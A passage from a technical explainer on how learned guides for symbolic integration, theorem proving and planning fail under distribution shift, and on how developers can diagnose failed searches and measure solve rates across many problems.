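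The other is *underspecification*, where models that behave differently elsewhere perform equally well on the training data and an ordinary test set. Suppose one guide integrates every product of a polynomial and an exponential by parts, while another checks the exponent first and substitutes where that is better. If one such integral in 1,000 needs substitution, a test set with 100 of them has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of including none that do. The two guides then get identical scores, so the developer has no reason to prefer the better one.

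### A direct integrator away from its test sets

Lample and Charton's model, which generates the whole antiderivative without a guided search, has been tested more fully under these shifts than any other learned integrator. SymPy can check the model's answers by differentiating them, so users can let it propose several and keep any that is correct. On its own test sets, at least one of its ten best answers is correct for 95.6% to 99.6% of problems.

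In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested problems slightly outside those test sets. They took simple functions such as k₁ cos(k₂x) and drew 1,000 pairs of coefficients between 1 and 100 for each. The model integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly, but its first answer for 17 cos(83x) was (1/17) sin(83x) instead of (17/83) sin(83x). Its first answer was wrong for 28% of the cosines and 30% of the exponentials, and all ten of its answers were wrong for about 21% of each. It never failed on k₁x or k₁ ln(k₂x).

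The difference is that integrating the cosine requires arithmetic on the coefficients. The integral of k₁ ln(k₂x) is k₁x(ln(k₂x) − 1), so the model only has to copy k₁ and k₂ into the right places. For k₁ cos(k₂x), it has to divide k₁ by k₂ and reduce the fraction. Welleck and colleagues conclude that it has learned this division imperfectly.

These failures occurred on problems that differed little from the training data. In a sample of that data, 99.4% of the positive whole numbers lay between 1 and 100, so the coefficients were familiar, although most particular pairs of them would have been rare. The model also failed when a problem it had solved was multiplied or divided by a constant, which a student would move outside the integral. Of the validation problems it integrated correctly, it missed 5.8% after multiplication by a whole number up to 100 and 12.0% after division by such a number,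 even when allowed ten answers per problem.

Larger coefficients are a real change of inputs, because numbers from 100 to 200 made up 0.2% of the whole numbers in the sample, and those from 1,000 to 2,000 about 0.1%. As the coefficients grew, the failure rate on exponentials, sines, cosines and tangents approached 100%, but the model still did well on k₁x and the logarithms.

Welleck and colleagues tested new combinations by adding up functions that the model could integrate individually. It integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly, but its first answer for their sum was x²⁰⁵/205. With ten answers per problem, it failed on 72% of sums of two such powers and 97% of sums of four. It did better on sums of validation problems, failing on 14.5% of those with two terms and 69% of those with four. These sums were no longer than the expressions in the training data, so length did not explain the failures.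 The model had evidently not learned the general rule that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals.

The model also failed more often on expressions longer than those it was trained on. The training expressions had up to 15 operators, and on new expressions of that size the model failed on 0.4% when allowed ten answers per expression. With the same generator set to 25 operators, the failure rate was 7.2%, and at 35 it was 49%.

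An automated search for failing integrals also found support gaps, such as 169 sin(4x)/x, whose integral needs Si, a function missing from the training data. The search found failures on far easier problems too. For the constant −104, whose integral is −104x, the model wrote x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625.

These failure rates may all be slightly too low, because Welleck and colleagues counted an answer as correct if SymPy timed out while checking it.

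Generating more answers helps only sometimes. On the exponentials, going from one answer to 500 cut the failure rate from roughly 30% to 3%. But where all 500 were wrong, the model gave its first answer an average probability of 0.94, and the 500 together held more than 99% of the total. A longer list would have added only answers to which the model assigns almost no probability. On sums of three powers, going from one answer to 50 only reduced the failure rate from 99.5% to 91.3%. Checking the extra answers was also slow, and the time for 3,000 sums of powers rose from about five minutes to more than two hours.

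Moreno Arcas (2026), in *Func-JEPA*, tested the same model as a baseline for a new system. With ten answers per problem, the model solved 68.7% of 300 integrals from the new system's test set, but 90% of a set meant to be harder because its integrals require integration by parts or substitution. Moreno Arcas points out that the coefficients in the first set are often larger than the numbers in the model's training expressions. This fits the earlier results, but the experiment did not vary the coefficients alone. The second set also has only 30 integrals, so each one counts for more than three percentage points.

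The new system, f-JEPA, represents functions as vectors. Its solver proposes antiderivatives and accepts one only if SymPy confirms it. Since its training functions came from different sources, the two learned systems can trade places:

| Integrals | Lample and Charton's model | f-JEPA | SymPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From f-JEPA's test set | 68.7% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Derivatives of random expressions with 6 to 8 operators | 99.3% | 44.3% | 71.8% |

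Each learned system does well on problems like those it trained on and much worse on problems like those the other trained on. Neither set of problems should be called the harder one. Lample and Charton generated their training data from random expressions. They produced part of the data by differentiating these expressions, which gives integrals with known answers.

Integrals written by people lie outside both distributions, and Lample and Charton's model did much worse on them. In Moreno Arcas's tests, it solved 97.5% to 99.5% of the problems tried from its own test sets, but only 56.5% of 92 problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, and 28% of 200 from the RUBI collection.

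### Proofs in unseen libraries

Learned theorem provers are usually tested on a random sample of the theorems in a library and trained on the rest. The training set typically contains theorems very similar to those in the test set. For example, a lemma about addition may be in the test set while the corresponding lemma about multiplication, with nearly the same proof, is in the training set. A prover can then do well by adapting proofs it has seen, which is useful within that library but may not work on a new one.

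LeanDojo, a toolkit for training and testing Lean provers, introduced a stricter split between training and test data in 2023. Every test proof had to use at least one premise (an existing theorem or definition) that no training proof used. Provers succeeded much less often on theorems chosen this way than on theorems chosen at random.

The seL4 experiments in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* include both kinds of test. Isabelle groups its files into *sessions*, which are roughly what other programming languages call libraries. Besides a random test set of 1,077 theorems, the dataset has 852 theorems from three sessions that contributed nothing to training. The success rates were:

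| Method | Random test set | Unseen sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search with Qwen3-1.7B | 74.9% | 61.1% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 7.0% | 3.3% |

Sledgehammer is a useful control because it selects facts from whatever library is available and did not train on the seL4 proofs in the dataset. Its success rate hardly changed on the unseen sessions, so their theorems were no harder for it. The guided search's success rate fell by almost 14 percentage points, and its lead over Sledgehammer alone shrank from 35 points to 20. The guided search also calls Sledgehammer as a last resort, which probably hides part of the loss.

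The success rate of the larger guide, Mistral-7B, probably fell slightly less. The paper gives it as 89% on the random test set and 69.8% on the unseen sessions, but also reports 811 proofs and 199 failures on the random set, which would be 80%. By those counts, the drop is about 11 points.

The GPT-4o result suggests that unfamiliar material explains only part of the drop. GPT-4o had no special training on seL4 proofs, yet its success rate also halved, although from a very low level. The theorems in the unseen sessions have more complex dependencies, which may lower the success rate of language models more than that of Sledgehammer.

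A new library also combines several kinds of shift. The proportions of the tactics change, and so do the definitions that appear in the goals. The names of local lemmas are a support gap, because a guide that has never seen a name can only guess it or copy it from the goal. Names are a problem even in familiar libraries. In the failed searches on a random validation set, 60% of the steps that Isabelle rejected cited a fact that did not exist in that context. The seL4 system tries to repair such steps by looking for existing facts with similar names, which depends less on the training data.

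Even without further training, the seL4 system also outperformed Sledgehammer and the other baselines on three unrelated Isabelle projects and a collection of loop invariants from program verification. Its largest lead, 32.5 points, was on a project about the semantics of x86 processors, which *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* describes as closer to seL4 than the others. The other three collections suit Sledgehammer-style automation, so success there is weaker evidence that the guide helped.

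### Larger planning problems

Planning shows the shift in size most clearly. A warehouse robot may learn from examples with five boxes and then have to move 500. The kinds of box and the actions all appear in the training data, but the plan is far longer and the guide has to handle states with more objects than it was trained on.

Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, set out three properties that a policy needs in order to work on problems of any size. It must be *closed*, meaning that it proposes an action in every unsolved state it reaches; *safe*, meaning that it never enters a state from which the goal is unreachable; and *acyclic*, meaning that it never loops forever. A policy solves a problem if and only if it has all three properties.

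Their example is a tower of blocks in which a gripper has to clear everything off block A. Two rules are enough:

- If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above A, pick up one of them.
- If the gripper holds a block, put it down somewhere that is not above A.

These rules depend only on whether the gripper holds a block and how many blocks are above A. They work for five blocks or 5,000 because every pick-up lowers the count and nothing raises it.

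Now suppose the second rule lets the gripper put the block down anywhere. The gripper may put it back on the tower, pick it up again and repeat this forever. Each action is legal, so an engine that checks actions would not catch the loop. The weaker rule might still succeed most of the time on a small training problem with plenty of free table space, and a few successful plans would not reveal the difference between the rules.

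Bonet and Geffner avoid such loops with a condition on the form of the rules. In the simplest case, no rule may increase a quantity that another rule decreases, so each quantity can change only a limited number of times. More complicated policies need a chain of such arguments. The condition guarantees that the policy is acyclic on problems of every size. The learning procedure checks the other two properties only on its training problems, so a larger problem may still contain a dead end or a situation that no rule covers, unless someone proves otherwise.

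A neural network offers no comparable guarantee. Bonet and Geffner write that deep learning copes better with large training sets, but its policies are opaque and generally carry over less well to new problems. They add that graph neural networks and the hand-built features usual in rule-based methods can only express properties that fit in a logic with two variables and counting. No such property distinguishes six otherwise identical towns on one ring road from six towns on two separate rings of three. More training examples will not help if the right action depends on such a distinction.

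A planner that searches can recover from some of these errors. If it records the states it has visited, as AlphaIntegrator's engine does, it will detect that the same block is back on the same tower and can then try a different move. But it has already used part of its search budget on the loop, and larger problems contain more loops.

### Whether checked steps protect a guide

One might expect guided search to withstand such shifts better than a model that writes its answers directly. The argument has three premises:

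1. The engine executes every step correctly, however unfamiliar the input.
2. The guide therefore doesn't have to calculate. It only has to recognise which step fits.
3. What it has learned to recognise in familiar problems, it also recognises in unfamiliar ones.

If all three hold, a shift that leaves the solution method unchanged should do no harm. Ünsal and colleagues explain AlphaIntegrator's robustness similarly. They write that their model has to recognise a pattern, copy a subexpression and choose an action, and they believe this is the main reason it is less brittle than Lample and Charton's model.

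For ∫ 17 cos(83x) dx, AlphaIntegrator's guide can propose taking the 17 outside the integral, substituting y = 83x, and then applying the rule for cosines. The engine does the division that the direct model got wrong. Sums should also be easier, because a single rule splits them and the engine applies it exactly.

Ünsal and colleagues ran the coefficient tests on AlphaIntegrator and set the failure rates beside those of the direct model:

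| Function | Direct model, ten answers | AlphaIntegrator, five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| k₁x and k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k₁x⁴² | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 20.8% | 6.2% |
| k₁ sin(k₂x) | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| k₁ tan(k₂x) | 17.4% | 14.1% |
| Solved problem divided by k | 12.0% | 0.2% |
| Solved problem multiplied by k | 5.8% | 0.1% |

The comparison is imperfect because the two models were trained and tested differently. The direct model had ten complete answers per problem, whereas AlphaIntegrator had five candidates for every step and could combine them in a search. AlphaIntegrator was tested on coefficients from 1 to 50. The direct model was probably tested on a wider range, because its figures are identical to those that Welleck and colleagues published for coefficients up to 100. However, the direct model had trained on numbers up to 100, while coefficients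 above 10 were probably rare in AlphaIntegrator's training data.

These differences are unlikely to explain a fall from about 20% to almost nothing for sines and cosines, so the argument seems to hold for those functions, but it does not hold for tangents, where AlphaIntegrator did barely better than the direct model.

The tangent needs at least one more step than the cosine. The engine has no rule that integrates a tangent directly, so the guide has to propose rewriting tan(83x) as sin(83x)/cos(83x) and then substituting y = cos(83x). But one extra step can't explain a 14% failure rate if every step is as reliable as those for the cosine. It also doesn't explain the 6.2% failure rate for exponentials, which have their own rule.

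What the tangent result does show is that the coefficients matter to the guide. AlphaIntegrator solved 86% of the tangents, so its rules are sufficient and its guide can find the derivation. The other 14% have the same derivation with different numbers. Either the guide rated a necessary step too low because of an irrelevant number, which contradicts the third premise, or it chose the right step and copied the number wrongly, which means that recognition was not all it had to do. (A slow step inside the engine is a remote possibility as well.)

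The second premise is doubtful for another reason. Choosing a substitution in integration takes more than recognition, because the guide has to write an expression that may not occur in the state. In Isabelle the guide has to name lemmas, and in olympiad geometry it has to invent auxiliary points. The more a guide has to generate, the more its task resembles the direct model's.

The third premise fails most clearly. KataGo has the rules of Go built in and plays only legal moves, but it still misevaluates groups of stones that form a ring. Isabelle checks every step from the seL4 guides, yet their performance still drops by more than ten points in unseen sessions.

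The first premise holds up, and it makes a real difference. f-JEPA is a useful illustration because its solver hands some of the work to exact symbolic steps. When Moreno Arcas added substitution and the reduction of trigonometric powers, the solver's success rate rose from 82.7% to 91.7% on its own test set, and from 17.4% to 44.3% on the unfamiliar random expressions. Exact steps gained three times as much outside the training distribution as inside it. (Random expressions contain many nested functions, though, so they may simply need substitution more often.)

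The engine's check also keeps a distribution shift from producing wrong answers. On five standard collections, the derivative of f-JEPA's answer was within 1% of the given function for 36.5% to 76% of the integrals, depending on the collection, but SymPy confirmed an exact answer for only 16.5% to 35.9%. The check marks the near misses as unsolved. A user would otherwise have had no easy way to tell them from exact antiderivatives.

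Models that write the whole answer directly can have this protection too. Differentiation checks their antiderivatives equally well, and Lean checks a complete proof as strictly as a single tactic. But when each step is checked, an error invalidates only one branch of the search instead of the whole answer.

Results therefore stay correct after a shift, but coverage may fall. Even with 99% coverage per step, longer derivations are more likely to have a gap, as the earlier calculation for AlphaIntegrator showed. If the new problems need 40 steps and their unfamiliarity lowers coverage to 95%, only 13% of the derivations remain complete, again assuming independent misses. Real searches can use alternative derivations, but length still reduces success. The seL4 system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose original proofs exceed ten lines.

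A distribution shift can slow a search even if the guide still proposes every step the search needs. A little less confidence in each step has a similar effect to pushing one step to the bottom of the ranking. In the earlier example of Levin tree search, with eight steps rated at 0.5 each, the upper limit on search time was about 20 seconds. If every rating falls to 0.25, the limit rises to nearly an hour and a half.

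The steps may also take longer. The engine is correct on any input, but its speed varies, and a time limit per step that suited the training problems may be too short for larger ones.

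## Finding where a single search failed

A failed search returns no answer, whether the problem was unfamiliar, a step was too slow or the budget was too small. A developer can tell these causes apart by changing one part of the system and running the same problem again to see whether the search now succeeds. This works best on a problem with a known solution, because the developer can then check what happened to each step the search needed.

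When a guide samples at random, a developer who tests a change should also rerun the original system several times as a control. If the original succeeds in three runs out of ten, one success after the change is only weak evidence that the change helped.

A search can have two faults at once. Suppose it keeps the top five proposals and stops any step after 2 seconds, but the useful step ranks seventh and takes 4 seconds. Keeping ten proposals alone does not help because the step times out, and raising the time cap alone does not help because the search never tries the step. Someone who tested one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither limit was at fault. It is safer to start with all limits relaxed. If the search then succeeds, the developer can tighten them one by one to see which ones bring the failure back.

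### Whether the search received a solvable problem

Changing the search can't help with a problem that the engine's language can't express. Six of the eight olympiad problems that AlphaGeometry2 left unsolved were of this kind, so the search needs diagnosing only for the other two. The wider language also explains only part of the progress over the original AlphaGeometry. It covers 11 more of the 50 problems, but AlphaGeometry2 solves 15 more, so the original could already express at least four of the newly solved problems.

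Translation can lose far more than that. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) tried to translate 16,459 claims about computer systems from TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems, into Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Their rule-based translator failed on 10,389 claims, Verus rejected the translations of another 765, and 145 were trivial. A language model then found proofs for 3,094 of the remaining 5,160. Excluding the trivial claims, 13,220 ended up without a proof, and 84% of those never reached the language model.

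Some of the 2,066 claims the prover did receive but failed to prove may be false. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't reliably distinguish a false claim from a true one that is too hard to prove. The simplest way to show that a claim is true is for another system to prove it. For a smaller test of eleven models, the team selected 40 claims that already had proofs, and at least two of the models proved each claim.

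Even two correct translations of a claim can differ in how hard they are to prove. Each of the 40 claims had one translation produced by rules and another written by a language model. Grok-4.3 proved 52.5% of the rule-based translations and 67.5% of the model-written ones, while Sonnet-5 proved 87.5% and 97.5%. Strelbytska and colleagues suspect that comments in the model-written translations gave useful hints. Rewriting the problem is therefore worth trying even when the original statement is correct.

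A problem can also fail to reach the guide. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) tested whether extra information in the prompt helps models write Lean proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 237 of 488 problems without extra information, but only 208 when the prompt included both a map of related theorems and entries from Lean's library. The obvious explanation would be that the extra text distracted the model.

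28 of the prompts exceeded the model's limit of 40,960 tokens. The server rejected them, and the evaluation program counted each one as a failure. Without the extra information, the model had solved 23 of these 28 problems. On the other 460, it solved 214 without the information and 208 with it, so the overlong prompts account for 23 of the 29 lost problems. With the map alone, the model solved three fewer problems than with no extra information, but one more if the overlong prompts are left out.

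Statistical significance does not rule out this kind of mistake. The prompts with both kinds of information also solved 27 fewer problems than those with library entries alone (p < 0.001), but the difference shrinks to three when the overfull prompts are excluded.

### Playing a known step

If the problem can be written in the engine's language, the developer can replay the known solution without a guide and time each step. This shows whether the engine still accepts every step and whether any step exceeds the time cap.

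The developer can also calculate the probability that the guide assigns to each known step, even one it didn't propose, by multiplying the probabilities of the step's tokens. This can reveal a fault in the beam search too, which may drop a command early because its first few tokens are improbable, even though the complete command is more probable than one it keeps.

Next, the developer can execute the first few known steps by hand and let the search continue from there. If it now succeeds, one of those steps may have been the obstacle, but the search also had fewer steps left to find. To separate these effects, the developer can restart from the beginning, so that the derivation is as long as before, and change only the guide's rating of the suspected step, moving it to the top of the list at the state where it is needed.

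*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* includes a large experiment of the first kind, intended to measure how much work the system saves human experts. The system received the first part of an expert's proof and had to complete it. Without help, it failed on 22% to 30% of the seL4 theorems, depending on the guide. With up to nine tenths of the expert's lines, it still failed on 14%, so the help prevented between about four and five in ten of the failures. When a long proof fails this close to the end, the final step is probably difficult. But a one-line proof has no earlier lines to supply, so the system may have received no help on some of these theorems.

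Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *ProofGap*, tested every step of a large set of textbook solutions. They split the solutions of 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 gaps, each of which asks for a proof of one intermediate claim. The prover may use the facts established earlier in the solution, whether or not it could have proved them itself. With eight attempts per task, three specialised provers had these success rates:

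| Prover | Gaps | Whole exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 35.4% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 32.0% | 2.9% |

For most exercises that these provers fail, they can't do many of the individual steps either. When Goedel-Prover failed on a whole exercise, it closed 29% of the gaps on average, and it closed at least three quarters of them in only 5% of cases, so inserting a single known step would rarely have been enough.

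Goedel-Prover closed only 75% of the gaps in the exercises it did prove, so it must often have found a proof that avoids some of the textbook's steps. When a search fails, a known step that the guide can't handle is therefore not necessarily the reason, because the search may not have needed that step.

Combining steps seems to be a bigger problem for stronger models. On a sample of 280 gaps, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each closed 87.9%, but they proved only 21.4% and 13.9% of the corresponding exercises. If failures were independent, a model with this success rate would close every gap in about a third of exercises of average length (8.66 gaps).

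The token limit is another possible explanation. Xie and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per attempt, whether the model had to fill a single gap or prove a whole exercise. A proof of the whole exercise usually takes more text, so some attempts may have run out of tokens before the model finished. A rerun with a higher limit would show how many did.

### Changing the limits and the guide

Without a known solution, the developer can still change the search itself. Each change leaves some uncertainty even if the search then succeeds:

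| Change | What a success suggests | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Keep more proposals per state | A useful step was below the cut | Whether other steps would have worked too |
| Raise the step cap | A useful step was slow | How much slower it could be on similar problems |
| Raise the search budget | A solution was within reach | Whether its steps were underrated, slow or just numerous |
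| Use a uniform guide | The learned ranking held back a useful step | Which step it was |

A failure after one of these changes is harder to interpret, because the change may create a new problem. Going from five proposals per state to ten doubles the steps the engine has to execute at each state, so with the same budget the search visits fewer states and may fail for that reason. A higher step cap also uses up time, because every step that never finishes runs for longer. The developer should therefore raise the budget along with either of the other limits.

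The budget test gives the least specific result. In Levin tree search, an eight-step solution with one step rated 0.001 and the others 0.5 needs at most 1,024,000 expansions. A 16-step solution with every step rated 0.5 has almost the same bound, 1,048,576. A budget large enough for one will usually be large enough for the other, so the test usually can't separate a solution with a neglected step from one that is just long. The two can be distinguished by their ratings, since only the first has a step rated unusually low.

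A uniform guide gives each possible step the same probability. It is easy to set up when the guide only ranks a fixed list, such as the 24 integration rules that John and colleagues use. AlphaIntegrator's steps can contain arbitrary expressions, so a developer would first need to list candidates, for example by treating each part of the integrand as a possible substitution. If the uniform search solves a problem that the learned guide missed with the same budget, the learned ranking made the search worse on that problem. If both fail, the developer learns little, because a uniform search is usually far too slow to find a long solution.

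An untrained language model is not a substitute for a uniform guide. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* ran its tree search without Sledgehammer, using two models before and after they were trained on seL4 proofs. Mistral-7B's success rate rose from 0.0% to 59.8%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 0.1% to 57.1%. A uniform guide would choose among steps that Isabelle can parse, but an untrained model still has to learn the commands and the names of the lemmas, so better ranking can't account for all of the gain.

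*Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) describes something closer to a uniform guide for Lean. The search sorts possible steps into nine kinds, such as rewriting and contradiction, and takes one step of each kind before taking a second of any. Without a learned model, the system solved 122 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, which equals the published 50% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL with 32 attempts per problem. The two systems differ in almost everything else, so the tie doesn't show that learning is useless. The problems that only the unlearned search solved would still be a good place to look for harmful rankings.

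### AlphaIntegrator's unsolved integrals

AlphaIntegrator failed on 1,270 (12.7%) of its 10,000 test integrals. Ünsal and colleagues don't break these failures down by cause, but their other results narrow the possibilities.

The engine's language is an unlikely cause of the failure. Every test integral came with a worked solution in the engine's own rules, so the language could express both the problem and a solution.

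Steps missing from the guide's proposals can explain only some of the failures. If the test solutions average 8.7 steps, like those in the training data, they contain about 87,000 steps. The guide's five proposals cover more than 99% of these, so they miss fewer than 870. Even if each missed step caused a different integral to fail, at least 400 of the 1,270 failures would remain unexplained.

In those 400 or more cases, every step of the recorded solution was among the five proposals at its state, so keeping more proposals was unnecessary. Either the search spent its ten seconds on other states, or the engine took too long on some of the steps.

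The number of states visited would help distinguish these two causes. Successful searches visited 12.9 states on average. If a failed search visited only four in ten seconds, something in the program was slow, and the developer should time the engine and the guide separately. If it visited several hundred, poor ranking is more likely. A search may also stop early because it has no states left to try. In that case more time won't help, and the natural next test is to keep more proposals.

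The quickest experiment would be to rerun all the failures with the 120 seconds that SymPy had for each problem. This would take at most about 42 hours on one machine. Any reruns that succeed would still need a closer look, since a longer limit helps with slow steps as well as badly ranked ones.

### The logs of failed seL4 proofs

For most systems, there is no published record of what happened during failed searches. The seL4 project is an exception. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* analyses 7.77 million attempted steps from the searches for 241 validation theorems that remained unproved, about 32,000 steps per theorem. Isabelle rejected 69.8% of them, for these reasons:

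| Reason for rejection | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a fact that doesn't exist in this context | 3,263,494 | 60.1% |
| Tactic does not apply to the goal | 976,398 | 17.9% |
| Unknown variable | 161,842 | 2.9% |
| Type mismatch | 110,717 | 2.0% |
| Tactic timeout | 102,099 | 1.8% |
| Syntax and all other errors | 812,869 | 15.0% |

The guide clearly has trouble with names, but that alone does not show that wrong names caused the failures. Isabelle accepted the other 30% of the steps, which would be about 39 of the 128 proposals at a typical state. A search can still succeed with many invalid proposals as long as one of the valid ones is useful. Knowing whether successful searches had fewer errors would help, but the breakdown covers only failures.

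Many of the accepted steps were probably useless too, because the 30% includes steps that led back to a known state. In the search for a proof about signed overflow, 44.2% of the guide's 8,445 proposals led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples. Only about 27% of the proposals led to a state worth exploring, but the search still succeeded.

Changing the system gives better evidence. When Isabelle rejects a step, the program tries similar names and also combines the facts in the step with other common tactics. The paper identifies 77 theorems for which the guide initially proposed no valid step, so the search would have ended immediately without these repairs. The repairs led to proofs for 19 of them (24.7%), so those 19 searches would have failed because of invalid steps.

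A second experiment used DeepSeek V3.2, which had no special training on seL4. With tree search, it proved 12.5% of a sample of 200 theorems, and 33% when the prompt also listed relevant facts and similar proof steps. This suggests that missing names matter a great deal for a general model, although the similar steps may have helped as much as the facts.

### Counting errors and measuring time

Timeouts look unimportant in the table because they make up only 1.8% of the errors. This is a share of the number of errors, however, and a timeout can last much longer than any other error. If p is the timeouts' share of the errors, T is the length of a timeout and t the average length of any other error, timeouts take up

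pT / (pT + (1 − p)t)

of the time spent on errors. The paper does not give the two durations. Suppose a timeout lasts 10 seconds and any other error takes 0.05 seconds, which is plausible because Isabelle can reject an unknown name almost immediately. The 102,099 timeouts would then account for about 79% of the time. At one second each they would account for 28%, and at 60 seconds for 96%.

With the 10-second timeout, the 3.26 million steps with nonexistent facts would take up only about 13% of the time. Eliminating all of them would save less time than cutting the number of timeouts by a fifth. The result would be different if the guide needed, say, 0.2 seconds to write each step, because timeouts would then account for 44% of the total, including writing time. A useful log therefore records how long the guide and the engine each take on every step.

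Even the share of time doesn't show whether the step cap was too high or too low. To find out, the developer can rerun a random sample of the timed-out steps with a much higher cap.

### How far the failed searches got

A separate analysis covers 451 failed searches from the test set and the unseen sessions. Only 3.7% had stopped making progress by depth 10 (ten steps from the start). About 24% reached depths of 11 to 30, 40% reached 31 to 60, and 32% went further. The paper concludes that most of these searches made substantial progress and then ran out of budget, and it recommends better long-range planning.

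A deep search isn't necessarily close to a proof. The human proofs in the training data average about seven steps, so a search at depth 40 may have gone wrong long before. The system's scoring rule also favours deep paths, because it ranks a state by the average log-probability of the steps leading to it. A path of 60 steps at −0.1 each scores −0.1. The search explores it before a path of three steps at −0.1, −0.1 and −3, which scores about −1.07, even if the proof needs that third step. Ranking by the sum would put the short path first, with −3.2 against −6.

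On the other hand, the system sometimes finds proofs that are much longer than the human ones. For a lemma about memory faults, the expert wrote a single line that combines several tactics, and the system found a proof with 29 steps. The depths therefore fit both an early mistake and a lack of long-range planning. The developer could test which is more likely by rerunning each failed search with the expert's first step already played. If many of the searches then finish quickly, an early mistake is the more likely explanation.

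The paper also reports that Sledgehammer did not finish any of the 241 validation proofs, and takes this as a sign that the remaining goals were beyond such tools. But this result follows almost entirely from how the paper selected the theorems, because any theorem whose proof Sledgehammer had finished would not be among the failures.

The paper's explanation for another group of failures is also doubtful. In 23 of the 241 failed searches (9.5%), the system found a counterexample to at least one goal. The paper suggests that these theorems may be unprovable because the benchmark left out an assumption. A counterexample to the original theorem would support that, but a counterexample to a later goal may only mean that the guide chose a bad step, such as replacing the goal with a stronger, false claim. Counterexamples also don't seem unusually common in failed searches. Across its evaluation,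 the system found an average of 1.3 per theorem, and 11.1 in the searches that had any, which implies that about 12% of all searches had at least one.

It is also not certain which searches the logs cover. The paper reports 692 unproved theorems, but its 2,167 proofs and overall success rate of 77.6% imply only about 626. The largest discrepancy is in the random test set, where the reported success rate of 89% conflicts with the paper's counts. The five depth groups also add up to 452 searches instead of 451, which is probably a slip. Some of the logged failures may come from a different version of the system or a different set of theorems.

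### When time is not the problem

In Strelbytska and colleagues' failure analysis, by contrast, timeouts were rare. Their eleven models wrote complete proofs and could use Verus's error messages to try again, up to ten times per sample. The test included the 40 translated claims, each in both versions, and 150 shorter tasks from an existing benchmark. Each model had three samples per task, and the analysis covers the 1,989 samples from cases where all three failed. The solver's limits, empty replies and crashes together accounted for only three of these. Syntax errors were the largest category, at 44% to 48% depending on the set of tasks. In another 17% to 24%, Verus could read the proof but found that it did not establish the claim.

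This classification uses only the last of the ten attempts. If a proof exceeded the solver's time limit on the fourth attempt and the model made a syntax error on the tenth, the sample counts as a syntax error. Timeouts may therefore have affected more samples than the three counted, for instance by leading a model to abandon a correct but slow proof.

Strelbytska and colleagues also report that 95% to 99% of the failed samples used all ten checks, and they conclude that a lack of computation did not cut the attempts short. But a sample usually ends only when it succeeds or reaches the tenth check, so nearly all failed samples will have used all ten. We can't tell from this figure whether an eleventh check would have helped. A fresh start clearly did help some models. GPT-5.6-sol-pro proved each of the 40 claims in the model-written translation in at least one of three samples, although 17%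 of its samples failed.

The causes of failure also vary widely between models. gpt-oss-120b proved none of the translated claims, and 82% of its samples ended in a syntax error. Grok-4.5 failed all three samples on only three of the 80 translations, and in all nine of those samples Verus parsed the final proof but rejected its reasoning.

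## Measuring failure across many problems

Developers can examine failed searches one at a time when there are only a few dozen. With thousands of test problems, they rely on summary statistics, usually the *solve rate*, which is the share of problems a system solves within its search budget.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 problems, 10 of them of a rare type. A system that fails all 10 and 40 of the others has a solve rate of 95%. So does a system that solves all 10 and fails 50 of the others. Someone who works mostly on the rare type would find the first system useless, but the solve rate doesn't show this difference.

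Fixing the rare type completely would raise the first system's solve rate from 95% to 96%. That gain is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1.4 percentage points for a 95% solve rate on 1,000 problems. Comparing the old and new versions problem by problem is more sensitive. If they differ on only ten problems and the new version solves all ten, luck is an unlikely explanation, because ten differences that were equally likely to favor either version would all favor the same one only about once in 500 times.

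### What ten problems can show

A separate solve rate for each group avoids the first difficulty but runs into another, because small groups give imprecise rates. Suppose a system solves all n problems in a group. If its true failure rate on that type is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n

If a system fails on a fraction p of problems, its chance of solving n independent problems without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a system that solves all n problems could still have a true failure rate of about 3/n. For ten problems the rule gives 30% (the exact figure is 26%), and reaching 1% takes 300 problems. Likewise, a system that fails all ten could have a true success rate as high as 26%.

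Mixed results give no more precise an estimate. If the system solves seven of the ten problems, the Wilson interval, a standard formula that also works for small samples, puts the true success rate between 40% and 89%.

A developer who can generate problems should therefore test far more rare ones than their natural share, then weight the results by the natural shares when calculating the overall solve rate. If rare problems make up 1% of the natural mix, and the solve rate is 96% on common problems and 40% on 300 rare ones, the overall rate is 0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 95.4%. The 300 rare problems need to differ substantially, because ten problems with 30 sets of coefficients each may reveal little more than the original ten.

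### Runs that stopped early

A solve rate makes no distinction between a run that was about to finish when it reached the time limit and one that would have gone on forever. Average run times can be just as misleading. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) points out that dropping the censored runs, those stopped at the limit, makes an algorithm look faster than it is, and so does counting them as if they had finished at the limit.

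Six invented runs show the difference. Five had a limit of 60 seconds, but run C came from an earlier batch with a limit of 10. The last column is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate* of the share of problems still unsolved:

| Time | Event | Runs still going just before | Estimated share unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | A solved | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 5 s | B solved | 5 | 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
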